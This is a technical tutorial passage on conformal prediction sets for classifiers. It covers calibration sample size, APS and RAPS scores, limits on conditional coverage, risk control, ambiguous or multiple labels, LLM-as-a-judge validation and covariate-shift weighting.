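With 19 calibration pictures and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is 90%, but coverage has about a 42% chance of being below 90% and about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 calibration examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 examples enough for most purposes.

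A builder who wants to be fairly sure of 90% coverage, not just to reach it on average, can calibrate at a stricter error rate. With 19 pictures, even setting the threshold at the largest score leaves about a 14% chance that coverage is below 90%. It takes at least 22 pictures to bring that chance under 10%.

The guarantee applies to the label recorded as true in the calibration data, even if that label is wrong, so more data can't fix labeling errors. This matters when annotators disagree, as discussed in the next section.

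### Choosing the score

When the score is one minus the probability, conformal prediction uses the same kind of single cutoff that Sadinle and colleagues derived for known probabilities, but sets it from data. They also use split conformal prediction to adjust their cutoffs.

This score also keeps the sets small. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, conformal prediction with the score 1/p(y | x) gives the smallest average set, where p is the true class probability and ties are broken at random. One minus p gives the same sets as 1/p because it puts labels in the same order, and conformal prediction uses only the order. Many earlier results of this kind assumed unlimited data, while this one holds for any number of examples. But it requires the true probabilities, which a classifier can only approximate.

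Users do not always want the smallest average set size. Angelopoulos and Bates argue that sets should be small for easy inputs and large for hard ones, and that using one minus the probability as the score tends to cover easy groups too often and hard groups too rarely. For example, suppose a fifth picture, E, is so blurred that husky gets 0.30, wolf 0.28, coyote 0.22 and fox 0.20. No label reaches 0.42, so the hardest picture gets an empty set, which lowers the average set size but omits the true label.

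In adaptive prediction sets (APS), a label's score is instead its own probability plus the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it. For B, husky scores 0.48, wolf 0.92, coyote 0.98 and fox 1.00. The builder finds the threshold from the calibration scores as before. For a new picture, the set includes labels from the most probable down, up to and including the one that brings their total probability to the threshold, so it is never empty.

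The new score needs its own threshold. The table uses 0.93, which is invented.

| Picture | One minus the probability, threshold 0.58 | APS, threshold 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| A, clear husky | {husky} | {husky} |
| B, husky or wolf | {husky, wolf} | {husky, wolf, coyote} |
| C, husky and fox | {husky, fox} | {husky, fox} |
| D, hyena | {wolf} | {wolf} |
| E, blurred | empty | all four labels |

APS gives the hard pictures B and E more labels, and E's set now always contains the true label instead of never containing it. The sets for A and D stay the same. If the threshold were 0.945, the clear husky would get "wolf" as a second label, while the hyena would still get only one. APS can therefore make sets for easy inputs larger than they need to be, and it doesn't add labels for an unfamiliar input that the classifier is confident about.

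APS is the conformal version of the rule in the previous section that limits the error for every input. That rule performed badly when the probabilities were inaccurate. Calibration guarantees the average coverage of APS, but how evenly APS spreads errors across inputs still depends on the classifier's probabilities, including the very small ones.

Small probabilities can make APS sets too large when there are many labels. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels gives one of them a probability of 0.60 and spreads the other 0.40 evenly over the remaining 999. At a threshold of 0.90, the APS set would contain about 750 labels, nearly all of them included because of meaningless differences between small probabilities.

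Regularised adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS, address this by adding a penalty to the APS score of every label below a certain rank:

RAPS score = APS score + λ × max(0, rank − k),

where k is the number of labels that escape the penalty and λ is the penalty for each further place in the ranking. With k = 5, λ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.95 (again invented), the set in the example shrinks from about 750 labels to fewer than 40.

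The penalty can only raise the calibration scores, so the new threshold is at least as high as the APS threshold. Sets for easy inputs may therefore gain a label or two, while sets for hard inputs lose many of their low-ranked labels. This is usually worthwhile when there are 1,000 possible labels, since few people can use a set of 750. But RAPS is more likely than APS to miss the true label of a hard input if that label is far down the ranking.

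For a short list, the choice is mainly between one minus the probability and APS. One minus the probability makes sense if each extra label costs money and it doesn't matter where the misses occur. APS is better if people will read a large set as a warning that the input is hard.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

All of these scores give the same guarantee, which is an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and their sets contain the true label 98% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and their sets contain it only 18% of the time. Overall coverage is

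0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.90.

The predictor's sets contain the true label at exactly the target rate overall, but they omit it for 82% of the hard inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a more extreme case, in which the sets always contain the true label for people in a group that makes up 90% of the population and never contain it for anyone else.

A limit on the error for every input, as in the previous section, is called conditional coverage. It requires

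P[y ∈ C(x) | x] ≥ 1 − α

for every input x. With α = 0.1, the sets would have to contain the true label at least 90% of the time for easy and hard inputs alike, and for every narrower group within them.

Average coverage also doesn't measure how reliable sets of a given size are. Suppose a predictor returns a single label for 80 of 100 pictures and gets 70 of them right. For the other 20, it returns a pair of labels that always includes the true one. Overall coverage is 90%, but only 87.5% of the single labels are correct. Someone who acts only on the single labels gets a 12.5% error rate instead of the 10% the builder chose. A later section explains how to measure coverage by subgroup and by set size.

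### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee conditional coverage at every input and still return useful sets. This result applies when the probability of seeing exactly the same input again is zero, which is roughly true of photographs because they almost never match pixel for pixel.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it by slightly changing the distribution that the data come from. They start with any picture x, such as a clear husky, and any label, such as "fox". They then consider a second distribution that is the same except that one picture in a million is an exact copy of x whose true label is always "fox". Under this distribution, x has a positive probability of appearing, so the guarantee applies to it, and the set for x has to include "fox" at least 90% of the time.

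But someone who collects 1,000 examples in the second world has only about a 0.1% chance of finding a copy of x among them. If they find none, their data look just like data from our world. Because a method's output depends only on the data, it has to include "fox" in the set for x almost as often in our world as in the second. As the copies of x are made rarer, any shortfall in our world must shrink toward zero.

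The same argument works for every label. Each one, however absurd, has to be in the set for x at least 90% of the time. Tibshirani and colleagues turn this into a minimum set size. With K labels, the expected size of the set at such an input is at least

(1 − α) × K,

which is 3.6 for four labels and 900 for a thousand. A method could do equally well without looking at the picture, by returning every label with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise. This is slightly more precise than the statement by Sadinle and colleagues that such a method has to return the full list, because the lottery satisfies the guarantee too.

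The theorem also rules out a method that returns small sets when the data are well behaved and large ones only when they are not. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its sets are this large for every distribution in which exact inputs don't recur, even a very simple one.

A method can still have good conditional coverage on particular data. APS would have it if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right. Stronger assumptions can also restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of the textbook prediction interval from linear regression, which has the stated coverage at every input if the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise of constant size. An assumption that specific would be hard to defend for the labels of photographs.

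### Separate thresholds for groups and classes

A guarantee for each group of inputs is possible because groups recur, even if exact inputs don't. The builder sorts the calibration examples into groups, for example by hospital or age range, and computes a separate threshold for each. A new input gets the threshold of its group. The rank argument then works within each group, so each group has coverage of at least 1 − α.

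In the example with easy and hard inputs, separate thresholds would raise coverage for the hard group from 18% to at least 90%, probably with much larger sets. The easy group's sets could shrink, because its coverage was 98% and the target is only 90%. Using separate thresholds requires knowing a new input's group before making the prediction. For a wildlife camera, photos taken at night may be a usable group, but hard photos are usable as a group only if the builder can define "hard" from the picture.

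Coverage by class is a little harder, because the class of a new input is exactly what the predictor doesn't know. The solution is to test each label against the threshold for its own class:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q_y},

where q_y comes only from calibration examples whose true label is y. "Wolf" enters the set if its score is no worse than the threshold for real wolves, and "husky" if its score is no worse than the threshold for real huskies. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this procedure, which is the calibrated form of the class-specific cutoffs in the previous section.

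The main drawback of setting a separate threshold for each class is that it requires more calibration data. If a class accounts for 5% of 1,000 calibration examples, its threshold depends on about 50 of them. By the Beta formula, its coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across calibration sets, compared with about 1 point for a threshold based on all 1,000. A class with fewer than nine calibration examples has no usable threshold at α = 0.1, so its label has to go into every set.

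Separate thresholds also guarantee coverage only for the groups that the builder chose. Even if one set of thresholds gives 90% coverage for each age range and another gives 90% for each hospital, coverage for older patients at a particular hospital may still be below 90%. The builder could make that combination a separate group, but each further division leaves fewer calibration examples per group.

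### Limiting losses other than a missed label

Coverage counts every missed label equally, although missing a stroke is far worse than missing a healthy scan. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, let the builder choose a loss, a number for how bad each mistake is. A risk-controlling prediction set keeps the risk, which is the average loss on new inputs, at or below a chosen limit α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the calibration data were misleading. Here α is a limit on the error rate only if every miss has a loss of 1.

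In their example, a classifier sorts brain scans into diagnoses. The penalty for leaving out the correct diagnosis is 100 if it is "stroke" and 0.1 if it is "normal". Multiplying each diagnosis's probability by its penalty estimates the risk of omitting it. If "stroke" has a probability of 0.02 and "normal" has 0.90 (invented numbers), the products are 2 and 0.09, so "stroke" enters the set before "normal" even though it is far less likely.

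The method needs a family of sets that grow as some setting λ increases, and a loss that never rises when a set gets larger. For each λ, the builder computes the average loss on the calibration data and adds a safety margin. The chosen λ is the smallest one for which this total stays below α there and at every larger λ. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 (the costs in the example would first have to be divided by 100), the simplest margin is

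√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.034, so the average loss on the calibration data must be below about 0.066 to keep the risk below 0.1. With fewer than 116 examples, the margin is larger than 0.1 and no λ qualifies. Bates and colleagues present this formula only as an illustration and recommend tighter ones. When the loss is whether the set misses the true label, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution works with as few as 22 examples, the same number as in the earlier calculation with the largest score.

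The guarantee is again an average over patients, so the risk can be below the limit overall and still be high for an unusual kind of patient, just as coverage can reach the chosen rate overall and still be low for that kind. Bates and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a doctor could safely exclude the diagnoses outside the set.

A related method, conformal risk control, limits the risk on average over calibration sets instead of with high probability, so it needs a much smaller margin. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that, with 1,000 examples and a limit of 0.1, the average loss on the calibration data only has to be 0.0991 or less. They apply the method to photographs that each show several objects, and define the loss as the share of true labels missing from the set. If the set for picture C contained "husky" but not "fox", its loss would be 0.5.

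## Working with inputs that have several true labels or disputed ones

A coverage guarantee is limited by the quality of the labels in the calibration set. That set usually has only one label each for pictures like B, which could show a husky or a wolf, and C, which shows a husky and a fox. A predictor calibrated on such labels can reach its target coverage and still omit labels that many competent people would give.

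### How annotation hides ambiguity

Suppose 100 people label the two pictures and can give each picture only one label. For C, all of them see both animals, but 60 write "husky" and 40 write "fox". For B, 60 are sure the animal is a husky and 40 are sure it is a wolf. Both pictures have a 60–40 split. If the annotators could tick every label they found acceptable, "husky" and "fox" would each get 100 ticks for C, while B would still be split 60–40.

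Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call these two ways of asking forced choice and response sets. They prove that, even if nobody makes a mistake, forced choices reveal which sets of answers people found acceptable only if the form has an option for every such set. A yes-or-no question needs only an added "maybe" that people are told to use whenever both answers fit. With four labels there are 15 non-empty sets, so tick boxes are more practical.

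Voting then discards most of the remaining information. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) write in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* that many popular datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, derive their labels from several people's annotations, and that the builders typically keep only the majority's choice. B and C would both go into the data as "husky", just like the clear husky in A. Similarly, an ImageNet photograph of several objects keeps the label for only one of them.

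CIFAR-10H shows how much disagreement such labels can hide. It adds labels from about 50 people, one per person, to each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. In *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) counted 857 images (8.6%) for which at least two labels each got 10% or more of the votes. Their image classifier was right on 91.1% of all test images but only 71.4% of these. If both figures use the original CIFAR-10 labels, the disputed images account for more than a quarter of the classifier's errors.

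The 8.6% figure depends on the 10% cutoff. It measures disagreement rather than how many labels are true, because each person could name only one. CIFAR-10 has ten fairly distinct classes. Label sets with many similar classes, such as dog breeds or skin conditions, probably produce more disputes.

### Letting people list every acceptable answer

Guerdan and colleagues studied how forced choices affect a different task, in which one language model judges another's outputs, for example as toxic or not toxic. Developers often use such judges, and they usually choose one by checking how often its ratings match the majority vote of human raters.

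This check can fail because people and models may break ties differently. Even if every rater and the judge consider a comment borderline, the check still counts a disagreement when people who are forced to choose tend to pick "not toxic" and the judge tends to pick "toxic".

Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They measured how often each judge would agree with the human raters on whether to allow a comment. The original raters had to choose a single option, so the researchers had to assume their response sets, meaning all the options each rater would have accepted. The key assumption was β, the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

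With β at 0.2 or below, Claude Sonnet 3.5 best matched the majority and also made the most consistent decisions. At β = 0.3, it agreed with the human decision on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small agreed on 84%. At β = 0.4, the figures were 42% and 100%. Choosing the judge that best matches the majority vote can therefore work well or very badly depending on β, which nobody had measured.

Scoring judges against response sets did not always help either. At β = 0, one such measure based on squared error selected Mistral Small, which made the same decision as humans on only 6% of comments, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A builder still has to check that the measure suits the decision the ratings will be used for.

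The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This result supports asking for every acceptable answer when a question allows more than one.

Collecting more ratings also helps. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from decisions based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. One rating per item worked as well as three if the rating form had an option for every set of acceptable answers.

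### What a vote does to coverage

Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 between "husky" and "wolf" on every picture, and the classifier correctly gives the two labels probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The majority-vote label is always "husky", so a predictor that always returns {husky} covers 100% of the majority-vote labels but only 60% of the labels annotators gave.

Conformal calibration on the voted labels produces exactly this predictor. With one minus the probability as the nonconformity score, every calibration picture scores 0.40, so the threshold is 0.40, which admits "husky" and excludes "wolf". A stricter error rate does not help, because no calibration score is higher than 0.40.

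If the builder keeps the annotators' own labels instead, about 40% of the calibration scores are 0.60. At α = 0.1 the threshold rises to 0.60, and every picture gets {husky, wolf}.

Real data are less extreme because people agree on many pictures. Stutz and colleagues note that voting makes little difference on CIFAR-10 for this reason. Voting matters when disagreement is common and more annotations would not resolve it, as in much of medicine.

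### Calibrating on what annotators said

Stutz and colleagues preserve the annotators' disagreement by replacing the voted label with plausibilities, which are label weights that sum to one. If each annotator gives a single label, a label's plausibility is the share of annotators who chose it.

Doctors often give a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead. The diagnosis ranked first gets a weight of 1, the second gets 1/2, the third gets 1/3, and so on. Diagnoses tied for a place share its weight equally, and excluded ones get 0. Each diagnosis's final weight is the sum of its weights from all the doctors, divided by the total weight of all the diagnoses.

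For example, suppose one dermatologist ranks eczema first, with psoriasis and ringworm tied for second, and another names only psoriasis. Eczema gets 1, psoriasis gets 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and ringworm gets 0.25. Dividing by the total of 2.5 gives plausibilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

The method, called Monte Carlo conformal prediction, then draws m labels at random for each calibration picture according to its plausibilities. It scores all of them and sets the threshold at position

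⌈m(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the sorted list of m × n scores, where n is the number of calibration pictures. With 19 pictures, ten draws each and α = 0.1, this is the 180th of 190 scores. With one draw per picture, it is the 18th of 19, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

The goal is now aggregated coverage, the total plausibility of the labels in the set, averaged over pictures. If a picture's plausibility is split 60–40 in favor of husky, the set {husky} contributes 0.6 to the average.

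With one draw per picture, the drawn labels are exchangeable with a label drawn for a new picture, so aggregated coverage is at least 1 − α. When annotators give single labels, this means keeping one randomly chosen annotator's label for each picture. A builder who has the individual annotations can therefore fix the problem that voting causes with almost no extra work.

With only one draw per calibration picture, the threshold depends on chance, and repeating the draws could change it noticeably, especially when there are few calibration pictures. Using m draws per picture reduces this variation, but each calibration picture then appears m times while the new one appears once, so the usual proof no longer applies.

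Stutz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the draws as m separate rounds with one label per picture. Each round gives a valid conformal p-value for a candidate label, and the method keeps the label if its average p-value is above α. Twice the average of dependent p-values is always a valid p-value, though the average itself may not be. The method therefore guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, which is only 80% when α = 0.1. In their experiments, coverage was close to 1 − α.

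They also offer a corrected version with a stronger guarantee. It sets aside part of the calibration data to learn how the averaged p-values are distributed, then adds a safety margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / (2r)),

where r is the number of examples set aside and δ is the accepted chance that they were misleading. If the examples are independent, coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ). The margin can be expensive, though. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it is larger than α if r is below 265, and every label then enters every set.

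### The skin-condition study

Stutz and colleagues tested this on 1,949 dermatology cases, each with up to six photographs. Dermatologists had supplied ranked lists of diagnoses from 419 possible conditions. The classifier's three most probable conditions included the voted condition in 72.6% of cases, so the researchers chose a coverage target of 73% (their abstract gives 72%).

Calibrating on the voted labels met the coverage target for those labels, but aggregated coverage was only about 62%. In one case, the predicted set omitted melanoma, a skin cancer, although experts had listed it. Monte Carlo conformal prediction with ten draws per case raised aggregated coverage to 73%, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

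The improvement comes entirely from the larger sets, because both methods rank the conditions by the same class probabilities and differ only in the threshold. Calibrating on voted labels at a stricter error rate could have given the same sets, but the builder would have needed the plausibilities to know which rate to use.

The predictor can also meet its target while leaving out less plausible but dangerous diagnoses. A builder who needs to avoid this should use a weighted loss, like the one for strokes in the previous section.

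The most important limit is that the guarantee covers what experts would say, which may be wrong. Confirming a patient's condition can require invasive and expensive tests, so the calibration data contain only opinions. If dermatologists consistently mistake a rare cancer for eczema in photographs, eczema gets a plausibility of 1. The sets can then omit the cancer every time and still reach their target.

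The guarantee also depends on how the builder combines the opinions. Giving a second-place diagnosis half the weight of a first-place one is a convention, and another would change the plausibilities and what 73% coverage means. Stutz and colleagues reply that voting makes assumptions of the same kind without stating them. That is a fair point and a good reason to prefer plausibilities to votes, but plausibilities are not a substitute for biopsies where those exist.

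### Getting back the full guarantee

Gauthier and colleagues replaced p-values with e-values to avoid the factor of two in 1 − 2α. An e-value is a nonnegative number with an expected value of at most 1, so the chance of it reaching 1/α is at most α. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so combining several draws keeps the guarantee at 1 − α.

Their e-value for a candidate label is its nonconformity score divided by the average of all the scores, including its own. The set keeps every label whose e-value is below 1/α. They use the negative logarithm of the label's probability as the score. If the average score is about 0.5 (an invented figure) and α = 0.3, the set keeps labels with a probability above roughly 19%, so B gets {husky, wolf}. At α = 0.1, the cutoff falls to about 0.7%, and B gets all four labels.

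The e-value method's sets are larger than necessary. On the 857 disputed CIFAR-10H images, with a target of 70%, it covered about 90% of labels, while the p-value method came close to the target with smaller sets. Gauthier and colleagues also consider a p-value version with α halved to 0.15, so that its proven guarantee is also 70%. Its expected coverage is about 85%, still below that of the e-value method. However, e-values also allow the error rate to depend on the data, for example to keep every set to at most three diagnoses.

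The p-value method does better than its guarantee, and Gauthier and colleagues describe the reason as an open problem. Conformal risk control, the method from the previous section that limits an average loss, appears to explain it. Let the loss for a picture be the share of its m drawn labels that fall outside the set. This loss is between 0 and 1 and never rises when the threshold rises. The pictures are also exchangeable as long as each picture's labels stay together.

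Under these conditions, conformal risk control keeps the expected loss for a new picture at or below α. That expected loss is the chance that a randomly drawn label for the picture is missing from its set, so coverage is at least 1 − α. The threshold for this loss is at position ⌈m(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, the same position that Monte Carlo conformal prediction already uses. By this argument, the simple method has the full guarantee with any number of draws, and a builder who only wants aggregated coverage needs neither the correction nor e-values.

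### Predicting the disagreement itself

A predicted set such as {husky, wolf} does not show whether annotators would split 60–40 or 95–5 between the two labels. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) first predict a credal region, a set of possible distributions over the labels, and then derive a set of labels from it.

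The method scores a distribution over labels by averaging the labels' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The calibration pictures' plausibilities determine a threshold, and the region contains every distribution that scores no worse than this threshold. The region includes the new picture's plausibilities with a probability of at least 1 − α. The prediction set is the smallest set of labels with a total probability of at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the region. Its aggregated coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ).

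For B, the scores of husky, wolf, coyote and fox are 0.52, 0.56, 0.94 and 0.98. With an invented threshold of 0.60, the region contains distributions that give husky or wolf a probability of 1, but none that gives coyote and fox together more than about 0.19. The set {husky, wolf} therefore has a probability of at least about 0.81 everywhere in the region, which is enough for δ = 0.2. For δ = 0.05, the set would need all four labels.

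Caprio and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, on skin cases sorted into three risk levels, and on three of the ten CIFAR-10H classes. Coverage was above the target, and the sets were mostly smaller than those an earlier method produced from the same regions. They also report that calibrating directly on drawn labels generally gave smaller sets than the earlier method, but their experiments do not compare the new method with direct calibration. Their procedure checks every possible subset of the labels, so although it is easy to run with three classes, it would be impossible with 419 skin conditions.

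Credal regions are attractive mainly because they might separate doubt due to disagreement about the label from doubt due to the model's lack of knowledge. Caprio and colleagues measure disagreement by the lowest entropy in the region, and lack of knowledge by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy. Entropy is zero when a distribution is certain of one label and grows as the probability spreads out. In both skin cases for which they report these numbers, this measure of disagreement was exactly zero.

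With their score, this will happen for every input. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the distribution that is certain of the classifier's top label always scores best. Every non-empty region therefore contains that distribution, whose entropy is zero, and the measure would show no disagreement even for B. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that other scores and measures exist and leave the choice to future work, but the version they tested cannot identify an ambiguous picture.

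### When several labels are true

Picture C shows both a husky and a fox, so we have to decide how many of the true labels a set must contain. The three common standards require at least one of them, a randomly chosen one, or all of them. The table shows how some possible sets score when the true labels are {husky, fox}.

| Prediction set | At least one | A random one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| {wolf} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
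| {husky} | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {husky, wolf} | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {husky, fox} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A set that includes at least one true label is enough for someone who wants a correct caption, but a list of allergens in a photographed meal needs to include all of them. If the standard is instead to cover a true label chosen at random, a missing label counts as a partial failure, and coverage equals the share of the true labels that the set includes.

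Split conformal prediction can provide any of the three guarantees if the calibration data list all the true labels. The builder gives each calibration picture a single score and sets the threshold as usual. For "at least one", that score is the lowest among the picture's true labels, because the set contains at least one of them exactly when the best-fitting one meets the threshold. For "all", it is the highest, because even the worst-fitting true label has to meet the threshold. For "a random one", it is the score of one true label drawn at random.

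The choice makes a large difference when one object dominates. Suppose a classifier trained on single labels gives a picture a probability of 0.90 for husky and 0.07 for a fox half hidden behind it. The picture's score is 0.10 for "at least one" and 0.93 for "all". If more than a tenth of the calibration pictures are like this, a 90% guarantee for "all" needs a threshold of at least 0.93, and many other pictures will get extra labels. A multi-label classifier would probably add far fewer extra labels, because a high probability for husky does not lower its probability for fox.

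Most image datasets record only one label per image. If that label is true, a prediction set that contains it contains at least one true label, so ordinary calibration meets the weakest standard. It doesn't guarantee that the set contains any other true labels.

Stutz and colleagues tested the random standard on images of one or two overlaid handwritten digits in different colours. They gave each true digit an equal plausibility and applied Monte Carlo conformal prediction. The method reached the 90% target, although the sets were rather large because the classifier was poor. In one example, the set contained only one of the two digits.

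A guarantee that a set contains a randomly chosen true label implies a weaker guarantee that it contains all of them. If no picture has more than L true labels, a set that omits any of them omits at least 1/L of them. The share of pictures with an omission is therefore at most L times the error rate for a random label. With two digits per picture and 90% coverage of a random label, at least 80% of the sets contain both digits. With five labels per picture, this guarantee falls to 50%.

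The "all" standard works poorly for disputed labels such as those for B. It would require the set to contain every label that any annotator gave, even one that a single person out of 50 chose by mistake.

### Telling ambiguity from annotator error

A minority label can reflect a reasonable reading of the picture, which should be kept, or a mistake, which should be discarded. Discarding reasonable labels recreates the problem with voting, while keeping mistakes makes the sets too large. For example, if 12% of calibration labels are random mistakes, covering every careful label gives only 88% coverage, so a 90% target forces the sets to include labels that nobody would defend.

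Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes of variation in ratings: real differences in how people read an item, lapses of attention, and having to choose one answer when several seem reasonable. They define a person's real view as the set of answers that person would consistently endorse when working carefully. This suggests showing people some of the same pictures again, without their earlier answers, and letting them tick every acceptable label. Real differences of opinion should recur, but slips usually won't.

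The number of annotators who choose a label also helps distinguish a plausible label from a mistake. If each of 50 annotators has a 2% chance of choosing a particular wrong label by accident, five or more will choose it on only about 0.3% of pictures. A label with 10% of the votes in CIFAR-10H is therefore unlikely to be the result of independent mistakes. With three annotators, a single dissenter has a third of the votes, and you can't tell from the count alone whether that person was careless or right.

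Careful annotators can disagree for different reasons. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the annotator lacks the context to know what is meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. If annotators disagree about whether a wolf-dog cross counts as a wolf, a clearer definition may settle it. If they disagree because the animal is too far away to identify, a clearer definition won't help, but a second photograph might.

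None of these checks catches a mistake that most people make. If nearly everyone mistakes a coyote for a wolf, they will do so again on a second viewing, and adding annotators will only make "wolf" look more certain. Finding such errors requires evidence other than annotations, such as a DNA sample or a biopsy, for at least some of the calibration inputs.

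## Handling inputs unlike the training data

Almost every rule so far assigned the set {wolf} to picture D, the hyena. Calibration did not fix this, and better labels would not either, because class probabilities don't measure whether any of the known labels fits.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Let f_k(x) be the density of class k at input x, meaning how common inputs like x are within that class, and let π_k be the share of training examples that belong to class k. The class probability is then

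p(k | x) = π_k f_k(x) / (π_1 f_1(x) + … + π_K f_K(x)).

The formula compares the known classes with one another, so dividing every density by a million would not change the result. A picture that would be extremely unusual for any of the four animals can therefore get a probability near 1 for one of them, as long as it is much less unusual for that animal than for the others.

A classifier can be most confident about inputs far from its training data. Suppose it uses a single measurement to distinguish two equally common classes, whose measurements follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of the second class is 0.88 at its own centre and above 0.99999999 at a measurement of 10, although fewer than one in a billion billion members of the class lie that far out.

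In *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, Guan and Tibshirani (2022) test logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes. It made almost no errors on held-out training data, but it confidently assigned most points from a distant region to class 1. The held-out examples couldn't reveal this problem because they came from the same region as the training examples.

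### What fails in the coverage guarantee

The proof of coverage requires the new input's score to be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose a wildlife camera took 80% of its calibration pictures by day and 20% at night. The prediction sets contain the true label for 96% of day pictures and 66% of night pictures, so overall coverage is 90%. If someone moves the camera to a place where it takes 80% of its pictures at night, coverage falls to 72% with the same classifier and threshold.

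The hyena causes a different problem, because no set made from the four known labels can contain "hyena". If 5% of new pictures show hyenas, no predictor with these labels can cover more than 95% of all pictures. Returning all four labels is as wrong for the hyena as returning {wolf}. For such inputs, it makes more sense to measure how often the predictor returns no label.

### Three kinds of change

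In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the class probabilities for any given input stay the same. Moving the camera to a darker place is an example, if a given picture still has the same chance of showing a husky. In label shift, some labels become more or less common, but each class still looks the same. In the third kind of change, new classes appear, such as hyenas.

Covariate shift and label shift usually exclude each other. Picture B had a probability of 0.48 for husky and 0.44 for wolf. If wolves become ten times as common relative to the other animals, and each species still looks the same, the correct probability of wolf for that picture rises to about 0.89. A method for covariate shift would then be wrong, because it assumes that the class probabilities for a given picture stay fixed.

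Label shift is the easiest of the three to handle, because a separate threshold for each class maintains that class's coverage however common the class becomes. With a single threshold, overall coverage can drop sharply. In the earlier example from Sadinle and colleagues, coverage was 99% for a class that made up 95% of inputs and 24% for the other class. If the two classes swapped frequencies, overall coverage would fall from 95% to about 28%. Guan and Tibshirani require coverage for each class for this reason. A builder who knows the new label frequencies can also weight the calibration examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighting method for label shift as for covariate shift.

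### Weighting the calibration examples

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adjust the threshold by giving each calibration example the weight

w(x) = density of x among the new inputs / density of x among the calibration inputs.

In the camera example, night pictures have a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and day pictures have a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each calibration score then counts for a share

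w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new input's own share goes to a score of infinity, since nobody knows its true label's score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

If the weights are right and the class probabilities for each input have not changed, average coverage on the new mix is again at least 1 − α.

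Suppose four of the 19 calibration pictures from the earlier example, with scores of 0.21, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.83, are night pictures. The weights of the 19 pictures add up to 19.75. For a new day picture, the threshold at α = 0.1 rises from 0.58 to 0.83, so every label with a probability of at least 0.17 enters the set. A new night picture has a weight of 4, which is 4/23.75, or about 17%, of the total. The calibration pictures make up only the other 83%, which is less than the required 90%, so the threshold is infinite and all four labels enter the set.

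The full list is a reasonable result here, because four night pictures are too few to calibrate on. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted examples a weighted sample is worth is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which comes to about 6 for these 19 pictures. Even an ordinary threshold at α = 0.1 needs nine.

If only the mix of known groups changes, such as day and night pictures, separate thresholds for each group are simpler than weighting. These thresholds stay valid for any mix, although setting them would also require more than four night pictures. Weighting is more useful when inputs change gradually and don't fall into groups.

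Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils (wing-shaped objects). Their predictor returned a range of noise levels instead of a set of labels, but the calibration works the same way. They randomly split the data 5,000 times and created a shift by drawing some kinds of test record more often than others. With a target of 90%, average coverage was 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

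Coverage varied more between splits after weighting. The unweighted method varied almost as much when it had only as many calibration examples as the rule of thumb for effective sample size suggests, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the same loss of reliability.

In practice, a builder has to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled new inputs. If it gives a probability p that an input is new, that input's weight is p/(1 − p). Average coverage was 91.0% with each of the two classifiers they tried. But their records had only five input measurements, and the ratio of densities is much harder to estimate for a photograph, which has many thousands of pixels. When the whole change comes through one simple variable, such as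 the time of day for the camera, they suggest estimating the ratio for that variable only.

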